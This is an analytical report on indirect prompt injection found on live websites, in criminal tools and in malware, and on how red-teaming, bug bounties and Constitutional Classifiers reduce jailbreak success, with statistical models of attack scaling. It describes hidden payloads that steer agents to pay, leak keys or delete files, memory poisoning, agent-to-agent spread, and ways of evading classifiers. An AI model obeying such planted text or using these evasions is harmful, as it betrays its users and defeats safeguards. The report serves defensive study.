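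The security company Forcepoint published a more alarming report in the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes planted text, or payloads, on ten live websites. Most of it was in places that human visitors don't see, such as comments in a page's code. The payloads asked for very different things, and half of them needed an agent with access to more than the page itself:

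| What the text asks an agent to do | Payloads | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment or donation | 2 | Access to a payment account |
| Reveal a secret key | 1 | Access to the key and a way to send it |
| Delete files | 1 | Permission to run commands |
| Open a website's administration page | 1 | A browser, probably one already logged in |
| Refuse to answer or process the page | 2 | Only the ability to write an answer |
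| Promote a website or person | 2 | Only the ability to write an answer |
| Change its output in another way | 1 | Only the ability to write an answer |

Sewani documents no agent that obeyed a payload, although he concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes". One payload gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. He takes this detail as evidence that its author wanted agents to pay immediately, and he may be right about that intention.

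Some of the other payloads look like jokes or puzzles. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows". The text with the demand for a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest. Sewani thinks a label reading "AI funnies" was meant to make another payload look innocent, though the site's owner may have been joking.

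He also infers from similar wording on several sites that attackers are sharing tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

#### Zscaler's payment sites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July by the security company Zscaler, provides stronger evidence because Zscaler tested whether agents would obey. In one case, an attacker disguised a site as software documentation and used hidden text to tell agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. This made the payment look like a routine step in a programming task. The attacker also filled the page with search terms to make agents more likely to find it.

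Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 language models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and Zscaler deliberately gave the agent no spending limit. The result shows that the text on this site could get some models to pay, but not how often agents with ordinary controls would.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described the fake address as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted this claim in some of the tests, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site.

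Zscaler found no victim whose agent had paid. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that these payments may have come from earlier attacks. The first site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent made it.

Later accounts can easily miss this distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report does not support it. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how common the harm is will count some attempts as losses.

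#### Criminal tools and malware

Criminals have also started to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes programs, sold on closed forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought these tools to wider attention in August. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one before the user has accepted it.

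Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and hasn't seen criminals use hidden text in emails or web pages regularly or at scale. It doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the sample PDFs. It says uptake is slow because criminals still do well by deceiving people and have little reason to change. But it cites a real scam page, reported in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page.

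Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums from February to August. It found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%. That figure combines all three subjects and does not measure attacks.

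At least one group has planted a prompt in malware as part of a real attack. According to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), the group added the prompt to a malicious script to interfere with the AI tools that analysts use to examine code. A prompt about nuclear weapons could plausibly make a model refuse to continue, so safety training itself may help the attacker. The prompt's presence in the script doesn't prove that it misled an analyst's tool.

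### Why harm grows with the agent's permissions

David C suggests that organisations estimate the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, then considering the worst that could happen.

A hidden line in a CV can therefore be a nuisance or a serious threat, depending on what the recruiter's assistant can do. If the assistant only summarises applications, the recruiter gets a misleading summary but may still read the CV. If it can update the interview list, it might give the candidate an undeserved place. If it can also search personnel files and send emails, a different hidden line could make it leak every applicant's records.

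Sewani makes a similar point and calls a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise. EchoLeak is a reason for caution about that judgement, because the attack relied on little more than Copilot's ability to read private files and write an answer. Permission to read can be as dangerous as permission to act if the answer can reach an outsider.

Coding agents often have both kinds of permission. They read files that strangers wrote, and they may also be able to access passwords and run commands. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, that let planted project files trigger a leak of sensitive data. The user only had to open the project and send the agent a message.

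More capable models can make the problem worse even if their permissions stay the same. Google notes that in the past, hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. An agent that can finish a long task for its user may also be able to finish one for an attacker. Limits outside the model don't depend on its judgement. In Zscaler's test, a spending limit below $3 would have blocked the payment whichever model ran the agent.

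### How injected text persists and spreads

An agent's memory can hide the source of an injection. For example, hidden text on a supplier's web page might lead an agent to save a note that the user wants this supplier's invoices paid without further questions. Weeks later, the agent loads the note along with the user's real preferences. The web page is no longer in the context, so the note seems to come from the user. Ranking instructions by source won't help if the memory has recorded the wrong source.

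A shared collection of documents can spread the effect of an injection to other users. Many companies connect their models to such a collection, and the software adds relevant documents to the context when someone asks a question. Zscaler warns that if an agent accepts a fake site as genuine, its mistake may enter the collection and affect later answers. Deleting the original text can make the cause hard to find. One of the calendar invitations Proofpoint examined contained planted instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete those instructions.

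Injected text can also pass between agents. A company might use one agent to read incoming emails and another, with access to its accounts, to act on the summaries. The second agent never reads strangers' emails directly, but if the first includes a planted instruction in its summary, the second receives that instruction from a source it has reason to trust. This setup protects the accounts only if the summary stays labeled as outside text and the second agent treats it that way.

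The evidence for this kind of spread comes from laboratories. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested a single email summariser with no safeguards, and hidden text took control of it every time. He also mentions PromptSpy, an earlier Forcepoint demonstration in which researchers manipulated a chain of agents that processed emails. The reports from Google, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Proofpoint on real-world injection document no case of planted text surviving in a victim's memory store or passing from one agent to another.

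## How testing before release lowers attack success

Testing before release lowers attack success only when the developer uses the findings to change the model, its classifiers or the product around them. If testers find 50 working jailbreaks and the developer releases the model unchanged, those jailbreaks will still work.

### The test-and-repair cycle

Developers start the cycle by defining what the system must not do. For prompt injection, this can be an event that a program can check, such as an email leaving the company. Forbidden answers are harder to define because no clear line separates ordinary chemistry from help with a weapon, so developers tend to list target questions that an attacker would need answered.

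Testers then attack the system and grade the results. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the answers attackers obtained with those from a version of the model without safety training. A language model turned that version's answers to each target question into a checklist of key information, and a grading model counted how much of the checklist appeared in the answer an attacker had obtained. The attack counted as successful on that question if the answer scored at least half the average score of the model without safety training.

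How developers fix a fault depends on its type. If an attack succeeds against the model, they can add it to the training data and reward the model for refusing it, or retrain a classifier to recognise it. Other faults are in ordinary software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. When CAISI combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, it succeeded about half the time. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

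The last step is to test the repaired system with attacks that were not used to repair it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 working jailbreaks and then tests it on the same 100. A good result may only mean that the model has learned to recognise those jailbreaks. Holding back 20 of them helps a little, but if those 20 use the same techniques as the other 80, the result will still overstate how well the model resists new attacks. Sharma and colleagues used a stricter test and held back whole techniques. Researchers can also hold back everything that particular attackers wrote, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a set of about 7,000 exchanges.

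### What each kind of test finds

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it works well for checking whether an old flaw has returned. It becomes less informative as developers train against the attacks on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to reveal much.

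In an automated search, a program generates the attacks. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI built it because its existing red teaming couldn't keep pace with its models, and uses it to find flaws before wider release. The main expense is computing time, which can be small. FAR.AI spent an estimated $24 on a search that recombined publicly documented techniques and found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness the search found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. This kind of search is therefore good at finding weaknesses that a developer could have fixed.

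Expert red teamers can invent new techniques, but they are scarce and each attack can take them hours. They also use automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after a model refused a request, experts at the UK AI Security Institute sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a recipe for a lethal mixture.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It brings in people with different skills and habits, and the developer pays only for results, though its staff must check every report. Participants may stop when they have done enough to earn the reward.

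Government institutes don't sell the models they test, and developers sometimes give them access that ordinary attackers lack. When it tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the UK Institute could use versions without safety training. British and American government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, among other flaws, and Anthropic changed the design of the classifiers in response. But the institutes depend on developers for this access, and developers still decide what to repair.

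### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers documents the whole cycle in unusual detail. A constitution here is a written list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to stop the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

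Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests covering the categories in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out any refusals.
2. Software produced many variants of this text by translating it, paraphrasing it and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model wrote new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques, including attacks that ran over many turns.
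4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless text, so that the classifiers also learned what ordinary use looks like.

When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data instead of waiting to collect real attacks.

The researchers trained two classifiers on the data. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if that estimate crosses a threshold. Because a single high score is enough to stop the answer, the researchers gradually shifted training from evaluating each score separately to evaluating the highest score so far.

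#### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The researchers explained how the system worked and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got the prototype to answer, and paid out a total of $95,000. For most of the programme, participants could try again after learning which of their answers had passed. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

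None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the unrestricted model's level of detail, although nine had answers to more than six. When the answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a software error then let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

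In many of the strongest reports, participants exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. Some reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points for incidental detail. The scores may therefore overstate how much dangerous information participants got. But participants earned their money once their answers had half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to push further.

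The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much such partial success would help an attacker. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but the real questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

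They also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each layer of protection contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% for the model without safety training and 14% for the safety-trained model. It fell to 2% with the input classifier and to 0.5% with both classifiers. The rates were low even without classifiers, probably because participants had already changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.

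#### A version people could use

The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and different blocking thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated evaluations.

The new classifiers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts that used held-back techniques. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

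The thousands of hours of human attack and the small rise in refusals are both impressive, but they come from different systems. Participants in the bounty programme never attacked the usable system, which had the small rise in refusals. The researchers also used their set of jailbreak attempts to help choose that system's blocking thresholds, so the 95% figure may slightly overstate its performance.

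### The 2026 successor

When Cunningham and colleagues tested the design further, they found two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless text and having the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which an output classifier could not easily interpret without the request. These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

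Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they had a cheaper classifier screen every exchange first and pass on only those it flagged. This first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags go to the second classifier instead of being blocked.

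In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. For every token, the main model already computes a large set of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm, which takes almost no extra computation. Training uses an average over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger the probe. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

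The researchers ran bug bounties on all four designs, this time with eight target questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with half as much detail as the unrestricted model's answers.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attack queries | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
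| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the drop in compute. The paper contrasts the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the improvement over the old design is much smaller in the paper's own comparison, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The evidence on security is also thinner than the rates suggest. Attackers found only one high-risk flaw in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and with so few flaws found, the difference between the last two rows could be luck. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

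No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got all eight answers at half detail from either two-stage design. But experts working outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks in the version without the probe, so the bounty alone would have made that version look safer than it was.

Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Its newer Fable 5 model also has classifiers trained from a constitution, and other companies have adopted similar methods. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that use the model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

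### How long experts need to break a model

The 10 minutes and seven hours that Davies cited in his talk come from two tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Both measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The expert could use a publicly known weakness in the first test but had to develop a new jailbreak in the second, which the Institute says took about 40 times as long.

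The Institute doesn't name the models, describing them only as leading systems released between 2024 and 2025. They may have come from different companies, so the figures may not show a trend within one product line. The short time in the first test mainly shows that a developer had left a known vulnerability unfixed. The Institute attributes the improvement to extra safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Davies notes that his team develops better attacks whenever defences improve, so the seven hours in the later test may reflect more than a 40-fold increase in difficulty.

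The Institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards. Progress was also uneven. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Open-weight models improved least, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

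The Institute continued to jailbreak new models in 2026. In May, The Star reported that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent. The earlier seven-hour test covered biology and a different model, so the shorter time does not show that defences had weakened.

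### The latest figures from developers

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that success rates for prompt injection were declining. Later results from the leading models mostly support this.

The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and VentureBeat. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra result itself. iAfrica reported the Gemini 4 Argon result from an independent tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI testing company.

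| Model | Attack and who ran the test | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection, Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection of a browser agent in 129 scenarios, Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | 0% |
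| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection of a coding agent by Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, Anthropic | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same test | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI's own set | Not specified | Not specified | 8.5% not refused |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not specified | 2.3% |

Comparisons between models are most useful when the benchmark and number of attempts are the same. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, though Gray Swan designed the benchmark. The figures also don't show how much of Opus 5's improvement came from fixing flaws found in testing rather than from other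 changes.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon do not show which model is safer, because they come from separate evaluations that may have used different attacks. In Gray Swan's own tracker, Gemini models had the two best results, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan also has business ties to companies it ranks. It developed a separate set of tests with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its attack tool.

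The GPT-6 Astra figure measures how often the model refused forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, not how often planted text took control of an agent. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques and says it confirmed the gain through offline tests and a programme of internal and external testing and repair.

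The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Similarly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says that direct attacks through the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

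The number of attempts affects the success rate just as much. In a Gray Swan test of the older Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Publishing only the one-attempt rate would make the model look much safer than publishing only the 100-attempt rate.

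### The price in false positives

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attacks. A classifier that stops 95% of attacks and blocks 0.05% of harmless requests will stop nine or ten attacks a day and block about 500 harmless requests.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. If the classifiers blocked only clearly dangerous requests, a jailbreak that fooled them slightly could let some of those through. With the margin, a slight error lets through a request that was probably harmless anyway, and an attacker has to fool the classifiers by much more to reach the dangerous material.

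Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models. It argues that the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026 reached only this margin, where the model did routine defensive security work. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this is much weaker evidence about how well it blocks other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

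Anthropic released Fable 5 with an even broader block on biology, covering almost all questions, because legitimate research can look like work on a weapon. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to a less capable model, so a false positive usually leaves the user with a weaker answer rather than none.

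In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block by retraining the classifier. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and generated new training data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users can now get Fable 5's help with understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and studying biology.

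Better training data can reduce false positives without letting more attacks through. Anthropic says its new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally blocks harmful and ambiguous research, but the announcement gives no attack success rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic plans to give researchers in those fields access through separate programmes for trusted users.

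## What a test result says about use after release

A developer may test a model with a few thousand attacks before release, but people send a popular model far more requests than that every day. The developer can still use the test to estimate how often attacks will succeed after release. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those attacks resemble the tested ones.

### What a clean test rules out

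Suppose testers draw 3,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none of them works. The success rate for the whole pool could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see at least one success in 3,000 trials more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 successes in a million attacks of the same kind. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

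A perfect score on a small test does not show that attacks never succeed. Anthropic reported that prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one random trial, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

A single successful attack raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 queries to its newest classifier design, so the bound is about 24 flaws per million queries. That is higher than the 18.7 per million measured for the oldest design. Bounty hunters don't choose their queries at random, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how little we can conclude from finding one flaw.

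The trials also have to be independent. Testers might produce 3,000 attacks by combining 30 jailbreak techniques with 100 requests. If each technique works on either all of the requests or none, the test gives little more information about new techniques than 30 trials would. When none of 30 trials succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10%.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

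> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.1%), the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. So even if all 3,000 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be high enough to give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 3,000 attempts.

The formula assumes every attempt is an independent random sample. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, asking 1,000 times is no better than asking once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation must come from randomness in the prompt, the model or its defences. It recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 suggests the attempts differed.

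Real results also differ from the formula because some targets are much harder to break than others. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time.

The table below shows the effect with two imaginary sets of requests. In both, a single attempt on a randomly chosen request works about 5% of the time.

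| Attempts per request | Success if every request has a 5% chance | Success if half have a 10% chance and half 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 82% |

In the mixed set, the attacker soon gets answers to the easy half and then makes slow progress on the hard half. A tester who extrapolates from the one-attempt rate will expect the attacker to finish much sooner than they do. But if the tester sees success level off at around 50%, they may wrongly conclude that the remaining requests are safe.

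### Scaling laws for jailbreaks

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured this slow growth on the leading models of the time. Its program sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with random changes to the spelling and capitalisation, until one version worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded for 41% of the requests within 100 altered attempts and for 78% within 10,000.

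The results for most models roughly followed a power law, in which N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model:

> −log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests the model still refuses. The two Claude figures give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut the left side roughly in half. An attacker keeps making progress under a power law, but each further gain takes many times more attempts.

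Hughes and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast success after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many requests can shrink much more slowly, because a few requests have such low success rates that they usually take far more attempts to succeed. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse is also true.

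Llama 3 8B fits this explanation even though it didn't follow a power law. Hughes and colleagues could jailbreak it on every request within their budget, so no group of very hard requests remained to slow the average down.

Testers can use the spread of difficulty to make better forecasts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate the curve from a small number of attempts, n, and forecast the result of a larger number, N:

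> share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The shape of the curve near zero determines α. If 40% of requests have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000. In tests, this method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted numbers apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used in the test.

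Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works best on the first attempt may not work best after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM at first but better by 15 attempts. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore lead a developer to concentrate on the wrong attack.

### Can injected text make success grow exponentially?

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied what happens when an attacker adds optimised text to a request and then samples many answers. They call the added text prompt injection, but it comes from the user rather than a third party, so the attack is a jailbreak.

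Without injected text, the share of requests that remained unbroken fell by a power law as the number of samples grew. Strong injected text made it fall exponentially on small and mid-sized open models. For example, suppose half of the requests are unbroken after 10 samples. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, about 16% will still be unbroken after 100 samples. If the share instead halves with every 10 samples, only about 0.1% will be.

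Their basic model starts with P, the probability that a sampled answer is safe, which varies between prompts. The highest value that P can approach is p̂. The model assumes that samples for the same prompt are independent and that the share of prompts with P within a small fraction ε of p̂ is proportional to ε^ν. For a large number of samples, k, this gives:

> average chance that all k answers are safe ≈ C × p̂ᵏ × k^(−ν)

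C and ν are constants. If p̂ is 1, meaning that some prompts are almost perfectly safe, the middle term stays at 1 and the decline is polynomial. If p̂ is below 1, even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of producing an unsafe answer, and the middle term shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. An optimised attack on Llama 3.2 3B reduced p̂ from 1 to about 0.9. At that value, the middle term falls to about 0.005 after 50 samples.

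Halder and colleagues built a second model to explain how an attack could lower p̂. It is based on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many possible low-energy states. The model represents an answer as a string of tokens, each +1 or −1. The most probable strings have low energy and form clusters, one of which counts as unsafe. Injected text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards the unsafe cluster. For very long answers, attack success grows polynomially under a weak field and exponentially under a strong one. Real language models don't generate text this way, so the analogy suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in them.

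The experiments covered open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, two ways of optimising the injected text and two sets of harmful requests. With a stronger OpenAI model, growth remained polynomial even under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that the type of growth depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. They did not test additional defences such as classifiers, so their results can't show how quickly repeated sampling would break a current commercial product.

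*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the polynomial and the exponential law. Biroli attacked five open models with random changes and found that the exponent was not constant. In one case it rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. If this pattern is general, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate later success. That could help explain why some of the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low.

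Biroli also argues that exponential growth can result from using a limited list of requests. The chance of failure on any one request shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts, and after enough attempts the hardest request accounts for nearly all remaining failures. In Biroli's data, this happened later when the list was longer.

The dispute is unresolved because Biroli's theory covers random changes to a prompt, not the optimised text that Halder and colleagues used. Any finite list will eventually show exponential growth if all its requests can be broken. It is unclear whether optimised text would have the same effect with an unlimited supply of requests. Biroli's absolute success rates are also unreliable, because in a blind check people agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's harmful verdicts and 79% of a stricter judge's. But the exponent rose with both judges.

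### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may also want to know whether a failure that never appeared in testing will occur after release, when the model receives many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure.

A refusal looks the same whether the chance of a forbidden answer was one in 100 or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the target behaviour. They rank the queries by this probability and extrapolate the pattern among the highest-ranked ones to larger numbers of queries.

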